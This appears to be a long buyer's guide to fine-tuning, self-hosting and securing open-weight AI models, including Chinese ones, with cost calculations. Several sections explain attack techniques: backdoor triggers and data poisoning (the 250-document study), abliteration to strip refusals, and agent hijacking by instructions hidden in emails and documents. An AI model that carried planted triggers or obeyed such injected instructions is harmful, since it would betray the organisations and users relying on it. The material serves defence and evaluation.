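### When general models overtake tuned ones

A tuned model can lose its advantage when a better general model comes out. Harvey worked with OpenAI on a custom legal model after ordinary fine-tuning and document search proved insufficient. In 2024, Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* reported that the company's own models produced 74% of a finished piece of lawyer-quality work, ahead of the leading general models. By February 2026, general models' scores on the benchmark had risen from about 60% to 90%, according to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026). Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS* reports that Harvey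 scrapped its tuned model after Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 all outperformed it.

Harvey later returned to fine-tuning, this time using an open-weight model. Morano (2026) reports in *GLM-5.1 Trained Into Top Legal AI Model, Outperforms GPT-5.5* that training raised Zhipu's GLM-5.1 from 85.3% to 91.3% on Harvey's newer agent benchmark, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Harvey designed that benchmark, so the result needs confirmation on other firms' work. But GLM-5.1 was already strong before this training, and a company that can fine-tune each new open-weight model can benefit from both its own training and general progress.

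The advantage may not last long. Chen and colleagues estimate that their training was worth up to seven months of progress by the leading labs. They put the cost of the final training run at under $450,000, but the whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, experts and experiments. Much of that work can be reused, which matters if the company has to repeat the training on a new model every year. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since June, so Bridgewater's comparison is becoming dated.

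Newer models are not always better at a given job, however. In *AutoLab* (2026), a test of long research and engineering tasks, Qwen 3.6 Plus did worse than Qwen 3.5 Plus, while three other developers' models improved modestly. The agency should run its hidden test on each promising release and replace its tuned model only if the new one scores higher.

### Who keeps the tuned model

Because a fine-tuned proprietary model normally stays on the provider's platform, the provider decides how long the customer can use it.

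OpenAI's customers learned in May 2026 that the company was winding down its self-serve fine-tuning platform. New organisations can no longer use it, and OpenAI's schedule says new training jobs for existing customers will end on 6 January 2027. In an email to customers quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, OpenAI said that tuned models will keep running until it retires the models underneath them. Tessl reports OpenAI's reason as being that its newest models need less fine-tuning. Harvey's experience somewhat supports that argument, but Bridgewater's results count against it.

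In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asked whether money spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted once OpenAI retired that model. According to the same post, customers could use supervised training only on versions of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement learning only on o4-mini, so they couldn't fine-tune OpenAI's best models. OpenAI says the investment firm Balyasny had put reinforcement fine-tuning on its AI roadmap. Unless Balyasny has made a separate arrangement, it will need another way to do this after January.

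Amazon's Nova Forge offers deeper training of Amazon's models, and a large customer may be able to negotiate a custom model with a lab. Terms differ between providers, so before paying for either, the buyer should find out whether it can export the weights, whether the provider may use them for anyone else, and how long the provider promises to run them.

A customer that tunes an open-weight model can keep the result, subject to the original licence, but the training may still run on another company's machines. Bridgewater, for example, used Thinking Machines Lab's. A company that does the same has to check the provider's storage and training terms before uploading its examples. The contract should also let the customer download the finished weights and require the provider to delete its copies.

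Even a model the customer owns needs upkeep. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) compares fine-tuning to keeping private changes to someone else's software, which the owner has to redo whenever the original changes. The customer should therefore store the corrected examples, the marking scheme, the hidden test and the training code together, outside any one provider's platform. It can then train a successor from a different base model, and staff who know why the experts chose each label can explain the difficult cases to whoever trains it.

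## Checking the security, origin and licence of downloaded weights

Bridgewater and Thomson Reuters both built their tuned models on Alibaba's Qwen weights, without access to Alibaba's training data. An organisation that does the same has to decide how far to trust weights when it can't check how they were made.

### What the customer takes over

The provider of a rented model patches the servers, looks for misuse and filters some dangerous requests. A customer that hosts the model must do all of this itself. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, also lists access controls, privacy compliance and the duty to report data breaches among the customer's responsibilities.

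The server software needs security updates like any other program. The weights are harder to fix, because the developer can't repair copies it has given away. If it publishes a better version, each customer has to notice, test and install it.

Proprietary models usually run behind separate programs that screen prompts and replies, but a downloaded model comes without them. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, therefore tested the safeguards of Claude and GPT with these screens on, but those of GLM-5.2 without any. Customers can add their own screens. Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* recommends using a guard model, such as LlamaGuard or Qwen3Guard, to classify every prompt and reply.

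The refusals that a developer trains into the weights are weaker protection. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software and stated no malicious purpose. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the refusals. One method, abliteration, finds the internal pattern that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. A bank should therefore limit who can alter its copy and keep logs that would show an employee misusing it.

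Moonshot tried a more durable precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data while keeping the model's general programming skills. Deleting the model's refusals wouldn't give it a skill it never learned, though a customer could try to teach it that skill with its own data. The announcement is Moonshot's own account. The bank's security team may also find the model less useful.

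### Dangerous files

Some downloads are dangerous even before anyone prompts the model. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, according to Gillin, and almost anyone can upload one. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, reports that the security company Protect AI had scanned the site by April 2025 and flagged about 51,700 models, which contained more than 352,000 suspicious files between them. Not all suspicious files are malicious, and the count covers the whole site, so it is little evidence about the official releases of Kimi or Ergo.

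An older file format for weights can contain code that runs as soon as someone opens the file. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and labels. Some models also need extra code from the developer, which a programmer should read before anyone runs it. The customer should download the weights from the developer's own account and check that the file's cryptographic hash matches the published one. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

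### Behaviour that the weights don't reveal

Model weights can't be audited line by line like ordinary software, where a programmer can search for code that skips a security check for one particular user. Kimi K3.1 Pro consists of 2.8 trillion numbers, and each word of a reply depends on billions of them. Researchers can trace some behaviours to parts of a model, but nobody can determine everything it will do by inspecting its weights.

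That leaves testing, which works badly against backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 100,000³, or 10<sup>15</sup>, possible sequences, and a laboratory that tried a million every second would need about 32 years to try them all. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the American venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, concludes that a customer can't prove a model has no backdoor just by holding its weights. It adds that implanted behaviour has survived several kinds of later training in experiments, so a customer can't count on fine-tuning to remove it.

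No one has publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Rest of World. The security company HiddenLayer looked for country-specific backdoors in DeepSeek-R1 and found none, according to Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?*. These results are mildly reassuring, because someone would probably have found a clumsy backdoor in a model that thousands of people study, though a careful one might still be undetected.

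### How few documents can plant a trigger

Someone other than the developer can also corrupt a model by planting documents on the public web, which models learn from. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many such documents are needed. The team came mainly from Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

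They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. To measure success, they used perplexity,

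perplexity = e<sup>−average(log p)</sup>,

where p is the probability of each token in the reply. Gibberish has a high perplexity because each token is hard to predict from the text before it. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, with rises of more than 200. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. The finding makes attacks on large models look more practical than if an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would take far more documents for a bigger model.

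In another experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. Similar-looking phrases did not have this effect, so testers who guessed the trigger almost correctly would not have seen the switch. More training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

The study tested whether poisoned documents could make a model produce gibberish or switch languages, effects that are easy to measure but of little use to a spy. It doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model leak passwords, or that the same number would be enough for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has over 200 times as many weights as the largest model tested. Attackers also have to get their documents past the developer's filters.

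Fine-tuning data needs at least as much scrutiny. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and again the attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. An insurer that buys labelled claims from a contractor should check who can add examples, because a few hundred bad ones could affect the model even in a set of 100,000.

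### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI has tested Chinese models since 2025, though it has not run the same tests on each.

| Model | Published | Agent hijacking | Censorship | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | R1-0528 about 12 times as vulnerable as American frontier models | Four times as many misleading party narratives as American models | Behind the best American model on almost every test |
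| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | No result | High in Chinese, low in English | Slightly better than DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | No result | No result | About 8 months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | No public attack succeeded | No result | Similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | No result | No result | Cyber tests only |

Agent hijacking is prompt injection against a model that can act. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise their email, and a message in the inbox contains an instruction to forward the user's passwords. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises 2025 tests in which hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details, all in a simulation. Agents using DeepSeek's R1-0528 were hijacked twelve times as often as those using American models, but the summary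 doesn't give the underlying rates, which could be 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI chose the strongest of 31 public attacks for each situation and hid them in emails, calendar entries and documents, but none worked. CAISI then used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American proprietary ones. It also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models did.

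GLM-5.2 did worse in a different test by F5, a company that sells security products. F5 scores models on resistance to prompt injection and jailbreaks. In July 2026 it gave GLM-5.2 a score of 46.58, compared with 81.13 for a large Qwen model and 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. The two testers used different attacks, and an organisation that plans to give GLM-5.2 access to its email can't tell from either result how the model will behave with the organisation's tools.

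Censorship depends on the language of the question. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party has a known position. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and about 7% in English. A foreign ministry that tested the model only in English would miss most of the censorship.

CAISI's capability results also show why outside testing is useful. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026), whose evaluation included private tests, found it closer to GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

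Hartford, who makes models without refusals, calls the 2025 evaluation a political hit piece. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited that charge by announcing in its presentation that "American AI dominates". Hartford is right that the evaluation contains no evidence of backdoors and that outsiders can't reproduce the private tests. He is wrong that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, because it also tested OpenAI's gpt-oss. But a comparison with one American open-weight model is weak evidence about whether DeepSeek's poor security results come from its Chinese origin or from cheap safety training. Hartford also complains that the evaluation blurs DeepSeek's online service with its weights. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the weights locally, so this complaint doesn't affect the security results.

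Buyers can't rely on CAISI to test each new release. GLM-5.2 is the latest Chinese model for which it has published hijacking results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. Kimi K3 trailed the best American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In June 2026 a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) responded to reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments came out the following month, so any such order did not stop all publication. The centre has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems among its duties.

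### DeepSeek's code for Tibet

The security company CrowdStrike found a trigger in DeepSeek-R1 that the model's developer probably never intended. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by Uyghurs". They requested each program five times with each of 121 combinations of details, which produced 30,250 responses. A second AI model scored the code for security. A person checked 85 of the responses and found that this second model had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

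With no added details, 19% of R1's programs had vulnerabilities. For an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% had severe ones. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though 27.2 is 43% more than 19. Each combination had only 250 responses, so the standard error of the difference is about

√(0.272 × 0.728/250 + 0.19 × 0.81/250) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 points. The gap of 8.2 points is a little over two standard errors, and with 121 combinations, chance alone could easily produce one or two that large. The Tibet figure is therefore weak evidence by itself. It is more persuasive that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, all made the code worse.

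R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, which Western models almost never did. Sometimes it planned the program in its reasoning and then refused. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Training to follow party doctrine may have taught the model to associate these groups with bad things in general, which then affected the code it wrote. A smaller Llama model trained on R1's answers often showed stronger biases, so a product can inherit the problem even if its base model is American. CrowdStrike published no results for later Chinese models. A charity that works with Uyghurs should run its own version of this test on any model it considers, including American ones.

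### Chinese services, Chinese weights and the DeepSeek ban

DeepSeek's app and API send prompts to servers in China, but weights on a customer's own server can't open a connection by themselves. Hartford suggests that anyone who doubts this monitor their network traffic while the model runs. An agent's software, however, can send email or fetch web pages in response to the model's output. A hijacked agent could send a bank's records to a criminal, so the bank should block every outside connection the agent doesn't need.

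The United States has not made this distinction in its ban on DeepSeek. On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an order telling 102 federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' applications built on DeepSeek's technology, and that no public record shows agencies using DeepSeek in working systems before the order. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* dates the order itself to late July.

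*DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that officials cited "multiple threat vectors", including servers in China and China's possible access to sensitive data. These are good reasons to ban the online service, but they don't explain a ban on weights that run inside an agency. The better arguments for that ban are the risks of hijacking and hidden behaviour. The Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security.

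The order does not cover private companies or personal use, but suppliers to the government need to be careful, because Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) describes it as covering technology developed using DeepSeek's models. That could include the Llama model trained on R1's answers, even though Meta made the original. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, notes that such products are hard to track. The order names DeepSeek but not Kimi, GLM or Qwen, although the US government could extend it. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government systems in early 2025, so a company that sells to several governments needs to check each one's rules.

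### Licences and missing indemnities

Some Chinese models have the simplest licences. Compare the Cloud's *Running Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Privately in a UK Organisation* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both use the MIT licence. Other developers write their own terms, which Cooley warns can limit commercial use or volume, require attribution, and ban using a model's outputs to train a competing one. Some licences require anyone who builds on the model to release the result on the same terms, which could force a company to publish a tuned model it wanted to keep secret.

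A licence may permit use inside a company but add conditions once the model becomes part of a product, so the lawyers should know about next year's plans as well as the first project.

Providers of rented models often promise to defend customers if someone claims that an output infringes copyright. A company that downloads weights may get no such promise, and Cooley notes that it may also lack protection against claims over harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory outputs. If a publisher sues a bank over text generated with Kimi, the bank will probably pay for its own defence. A company that hosts open-weight models for customers may offer some protection by contract, but customers then have to send it their prompts.

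### EU duties for those who modify a model

The EU's AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on their developers. It exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The summary is worth reading because it may be the only information a customer gets about the training data.

A customer can become a provider by modifying a model heavily. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, this generally happens if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The customer then has to meet the provider's duties, but only for its own changes and training data. If it can't find out how much computation the original took, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for models that the Act classes as a systemic risk,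 and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for others.

Most fine-tuning is far below either figure. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights at a time, so tuning it on a billion tokens would take

6 × (1.04 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>9</sup> ≈ 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations,

about a fiftieth of the lower threshold. With the 200 billion tokens that Thomson Reuters used on Qwen, the total would be about 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup>. That is above the lower threshold and well below the higher one, so the company would have to establish which class Kimi belongs to.

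How an organisation uses a model may matter more than how much it trains the model. The Act treats some uses as high-risk, including deciding who qualifies for public benefits. An agency that builds such a system on a downloaded model and runs it under its own name would probably count as the system's provider, even if it never changed the weights. It would then have duties on risk management, documentation and human oversight. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone these rules, so the agency should check when they take effect.

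### What customers can't check in proprietary models

Customers of proprietary models face many of the same risks and have fewer ways to investigate them. OpenAI and Anthropic also train on text from the web, and Souly and colleagues repeated some of their fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public API. Only the lab can search its training data for poisoned text. Customers also can't keep a copy of the exact model they tested, or see its full reasoning, as CrowdStrike did when it investigated R1's refusals.

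Customers of proprietary models get a company that can fix a fault for everyone at once, and a contract to enforce if it doesn't. The American government also reviews some proprietary models before release. Cooley cites reports that the guidelines for this review don't apply to open-weight models. The guidelines are not public, so a customer can't easily tell what a review covered.

A proprietary model's safeguards can also hinder a security team, and ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* quotes a warning that this could happen during an attack. When attackers used automated agents against Hugging Face, the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Lawfare quotes Hugging Face's statement that the analysis took hours instead of days, and no sensitive data had to leave the company.

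For a bank, the developer's nationality is therefore a poor substitute for testing. A Chinese model on an isolated server, with no tools and a person checking its summaries, may be safer than an American agent that can read every inbox and send email unsupervised.

### An acceptance checklist

The organisation should complete these checks before a downloaded model handles real work.

| Check | What to do | Reason to reject or restrict the model |
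|---|---|---|
| Origin | Download from the developer's account, record the version and compare the hash | The hash differs, or a stranger uploaded the file |
| File | Use safetensors, read any extra code and open the model first on an isolated machine | The model needs code that nobody has reviewed |
| Set-up | Reproduce a few of the developer's published scores, as CAISI does | Scores fall well short, which suggests a faulty installation |
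| Licence | Have a lawyer compare it with every planned use, including fine-tuning and resale | A planned use breaches the terms |
| Bans | Ask suppliers which models their products contain or learned from | A government customer forbids one of them |
| Hidden behaviour | Repeat the organisation's own test with its name, clients, countries and sensitive subjects in the prompts, in every language staff use | Errors or refusals rise beyond a limit set in advance |
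| Hijacking | Plant hostile instructions in test emails, calendar entries and documents | The agent obeys, in which case it should lose the tool or need a person's approval |
| Safeguards | Send forbidden requests with the guard model on and off | Harmful replies get past the guard model |
| Network | Block outside connections and log every attempt | The server tries to reach an unknown address |
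| Responsibility | Name the people who install patches and read alerts, and ask the insurer what it covers | Nobody accepts the job |

The organisation should repeat the tests for hidden behaviour, hijacking and safeguards after each fine-tuning run and for each new version. A model that passes them all could still have a backdoor, so the organisation should also limit what the model can do without human approval.

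## Comparing the cost of self-hosting with the cost of a paid service

Kimi and Ergo are free to download, but running either requires expensive chips and staff who can maintain them. Companies have more reason to work out whether self-hosting is worthwhile now that agents have raised their bills for rented models. Fortune reports that Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months. Spending also varies widely between users. *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, a test of self-hosting by the Belgian research centre imec, cites data in which the median employee uses about $140 of AI services a year and the heaviest 1% of users each use around $90,000 or more.

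### Three prices

A customer can pay by the token for a proprietary model or for an open-weight model that another company hosts, or pay by the hour for hardware. The hardware costs the same whether or not anyone uses it. These were the main list prices at the start of December 2026, in dollars per million tokens.

| Model and seller | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
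| GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Ergo, Amazon Bedrock | 1.00 | 0.03 | 3.00 |
| Ergo, cheapest outside host | 0.90 | 0.027 | 2.70 |

The Fable prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The GPT-6.2 and Ergo prices come from the price-comparison site ModelIndex, in *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026) and *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Luna's input price is a tenth of Ergo's, so a proprietary model isn't always the more expensive choice. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) describes Luna as a lower-tier model for common tasks.

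Moonshot also charges by the token for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Kimi's *Model Pricing* lists a 40% discount for large jobs that can wait. Mozilla reported in September that the leading open-weight model scored two index points below Fable 5 and cost 30% as much. Anthropic has since cut the price of its top model by a fifth.

The cached price matters most for agents. An agent resends the whole conversation at every step, and the provider charges less for the part it has already processed. According to imec, up to 98% of a coding agent's input can be cached. A job that reads two million tokens, 98% of them cached, and writes 20,000 would cost about $1.51 with Fable 5.2, $1.90 with Astra and $0.16 with Ergo on Bedrock, ignoring any charge for storing the cache. Without caching, the same job would cost $16.80 with Fable. Two models with the same headline price can therefore cost quite different amounts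 to run if their cached prices differ.

Governments may pay a little more. Anthropic adds 10% for processing data only in the United States, and OpenAI adds 10% for the version that meets FedRAMP, the American government's security standard for cloud services.

### Fitting Ergo into a server

To run Ergo itself, an organisation needs enough fast memory for all the weights:

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight.

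Ergo's 1.1 trillion weights take up 1.1 terabytes at one byte each, or 550 gigabytes at half a byte each. Amazon's smallest file is larger, at 626 gigabytes, probably because it stores some parts of the model at higher precision. SemiAnalysis notes that Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, which stores most of its weights in half a byte each.

An Nvidia H200, a common accelerator (a chip built for AI work), has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. At one byte per weight, Ergo would leave only 28 gigabytes free, while the smallest file would leave about 500. The server uses the free memory to store intermediate results for the text of every open conversation. If a long agent session took up ten gigabytes, a server loaded with the smallest file could hold about 50 sessions at once.

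Gupta reports in *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that a server with eight H200s, or eight of the newer B200s, sells for $400,000 to $500,000. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights and needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory even if each weight takes only half a byte. That is more than one H200 server has, so a buyer would have to link two or buy one whose chips have more memory.

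Ergo uses only about 55 billion weights, or 5% of the total, for each token. Models of this type, called mixtures of experts, divide most of their weights into blocks, and a small part of the model selects a few blocks for each token. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight used, so Ergo needs about 110 billion operations per token. A model of the same size that used every weight would need 2.2 trillion, which would make it much more expensive to run. But all of Ergo's weights must still be kept in memory, because the next token or another user's request may need different blocks, and fetching them from disk each time would be far too slow.

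### The break-even volume

Let F be the fixed monthly cost of self-hosting, p the price of a paid service per million tokens, and c the extra cost of processing a million tokens on the organisation's own hardware. Self-hosting saves p − c on every million tokens, so it is cheaper above a monthly volume of

V = F / (p − c) million tokens.

Suppose a bank buys a server for $450,000 and uses it for five years, which comes to $7,500 a month. Electricity adds about $2,000 a month if the server draws 14 kilowatts at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Half an engineer's time might cost $8,500, and evaluation, repairs and space might add another $2,000. F is then $20,000 a month, and c is close to zero because F already includes the electricity.

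The bank also needs to know how many tokens the server can process. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 tokens per second per chip, counting both input and output, when each user receives 50 tokens per second. Ergo has about 50% more active weights than R1, so 5,000 tokens per second is a reasonable guess for eight chips. At that rate, the server would process 13.1 billion tokens a month.

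SemiAnalysis' test used eight input tokens for each output token. At that mix, without caching, a million tokens cost $1.22 for Ergo on Bedrock, $2.89 for GPT-6.2 Sol and $11.56 for Fable 5.2. Self-hosting breaks even with these services at 16.4 billion, 6.9 billion and 1.7 billion tokens a month, respectively.

| Server's utilisation | Tokens a month | Bank's cost per million | Paid services it beats |
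|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 13.1 billion | $1.52 | Sol and Fable 5.2 |
| Half | 6.6 billion | $3.04 | Fable 5.2 |
| One-tenth | 1.3 billion | $15.22 | None of the three |

The bank can't break even against Ergo on Bedrock, because doing so would require processing more tokens than the server can handle. This is consistent with a test by the website ComputingForGeeks, reported by Gupta, in which running Ergo privately on eight rented H200s cost about twice the Bedrock price. To break even, the server has to be busy 53% of the time against Sol and 13% against Fable.

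Staff are the largest cost in this example. If the bank paid only for hardware and electricity, self-hosting would cost less than Bedrock at 59% utilisation. A company with twenty busy servers doesn't need ten engineers, so it could get much closer to that figure than a bank with one server.

Hosts have two other advantages. First, they pay less for chips. SemiAnalysis puts an H200 at $1.22 an hour for the largest cloud companies and $2.05 at retail. GMI Cloud, which rents out chips, advertises $2.60 and lists a competitor at $6.31. Second, when one customer isn't using a chip, hosts can use it for another. Spheron, which rents chips to people who want to host their own models, concedes that Bedrock is often cheaper per token for common models.

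Using older chips can make self-hosting more expensive. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, the H100 rents for nearly the same hourly price as the newer H200, but running the model costs $4.38 per million tokens on the H100 and $0.34 on the H200. Memory is probably part of the reason, since R1's weights don't fit on eight H100s at one byte per weight.

### How busy a server really is

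A server that runs at full capacity for eight hours every weekday is busy for only 24% of the week. imec cites average utilisation of 15 to 22% for companies that run models for their own programmers, and considers even 25 to 35% generous. Demand dips at lunch and almost disappears at night, but the organisation has to buy enough chips for the mid-afternoon peak.

Scheduled agents can use some of the idle time, for instance by working through bug reports overnight, but this only helps if the organisation wanted the work done anyway. A service that must not fail also needs a second server, which roughly halves average utilisation.

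Renting by the hour lets the customer switch the chips off at night, though someone then has to load the model again every morning. IntuitionLabs reports that commitments of several years cut rental prices by 25 to 50%, but the customer then pays for the chips even when they are idle.

### What imec measured

In July 2026 imec had several models attempt the same 64 programming tasks from the public benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. It compared the cost of the developers' own paid services with the cost of rented and purchased chips. Dividing imec's costs by the number of tasks each model solved gives the following cost per solved task.

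| Model and hardware | Tasks solved | Developer's service | Rented chips | Purchased chips, 30% busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, one H200 | 37.1% | $2.43 | $0.07 | $0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, four H200s | 41.9% | $0.08 | $0.27 | $0.24 |
| GLM-5.2, eight B200s | 63.3% | $2.27 | $1.76 | $1.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.5% | $2.45 | Not available | Not available |

DeepSeek charged so little that four H200s would have to be 89% busy for five years to match its price. Alibaba's service was expensive for Qwen3.6 because it gave no discount for cached input. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 on these tasks, and according to imec, a purchased server running GLM-5.2 needs to be only 15% busy to cost less than the paid services for either model.

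That threshold is too low for most buyers. imec left out electricity and maintenance, and its figures imply a server price of about $360,000. If the server cost $20,000 a month in total, as in the bank's case, the threshold would be about 50%, which few organisations reach. imec also based its costs on the load that got the most work out of the chips, but programmers would prefer a lighter one. Even with only eight people using GLM-5.2 at once, tasks took three times as long as with Claude. However, imec had not yet tuned the software, which it expects can sometimes double the amount of work a server can do.

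imec's GLM-5.2 server also produced only about 175 tokens of output a second, less than a third of the output that the bank's example assumes for Ergo. Long programming sessions are much harder work for a server than short chats, so a buyer should measure speed on its own tasks before ordering anything.

Self-hosting cost one company more than a paid service but saved another money. *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (Downing, 2026) describes a firm that paid $13,200 a month for the chips, twice its Claude bill, and could not match DeepSeek's list price either. *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Revolut, the British financial company, cut its coding costs by hosting a model itself instead of using Claude. The most likely explanation for the difference is volume of use. A firm that spends about $6,600 a month on Claude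 will struggle to keep four H200s busy, while Revolut has far more programmers.

### Cost per finished task

A cheap token is no bargain if the model needs many more of them. imec warns that a small model may use ten times as many tokens on a job, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Failed attempts also cost money. If each attempt costs a, a person spends r checking it, and the model succeeds with probability s, the expected cost of a finished task is

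(a + r) / s.

On Amazon's own software-engineering test, Ergo costs $1.41 per attempt and succeeds 65.4% of the time, while Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $1.58 and succeeds 58.6% of the time. Excluding the cost of checking the work, each successful task costs $2.16 with Ergo and $2.70 with Kimi. Ergo is therefore 11% cheaper per attempt and 20% cheaper per successful task.

Checking usually costs much more than the model. If a programmer spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, at $80 an hour, r is $20 and Ergo's cost per finished task rises to about $32.70. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeds 85.3% of the time on the same test, so it could cost up to $7.90 per attempt, more than five times as much as Ergo, and still cost less per finished task.

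The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. This makes the weaker model look better than it is, because a model that has failed a task will often fail it again. The gap between the two models is largest on long tasks. Amazon reports that on its longest tasks, Ergo succeeds 20.5% of the time and Fable 5.2 succeeds 72.6% of the time.

A cheap model is the more economical choice for easy work that it gets right without anyone checking. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) reports that V4-Flash cost less than a hundredth as much as Fable 5 to run through a set of benchmark tests.

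### Buying hardware while prices fall

The bank's calculation assumes that prices stay the same for five years, and they probably won't. Mozilla finds that the price of the cheapest model at GPT-4's level fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold each year. OpenAI cut the prices of Sol and Luna by at least half in September 2026. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) presents Ergo as Amazon's entry into the race to sell businesses cheaper AI.

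If a paid service as good as today's Fable 5.2 cost a third as much a year from now, the bank's server would have to be busy 40% of the time to break even, instead of 13%. If the price then fell by the same proportion again, the server could not break even at any level of use, and the bank would still have three years of its cost to write off.

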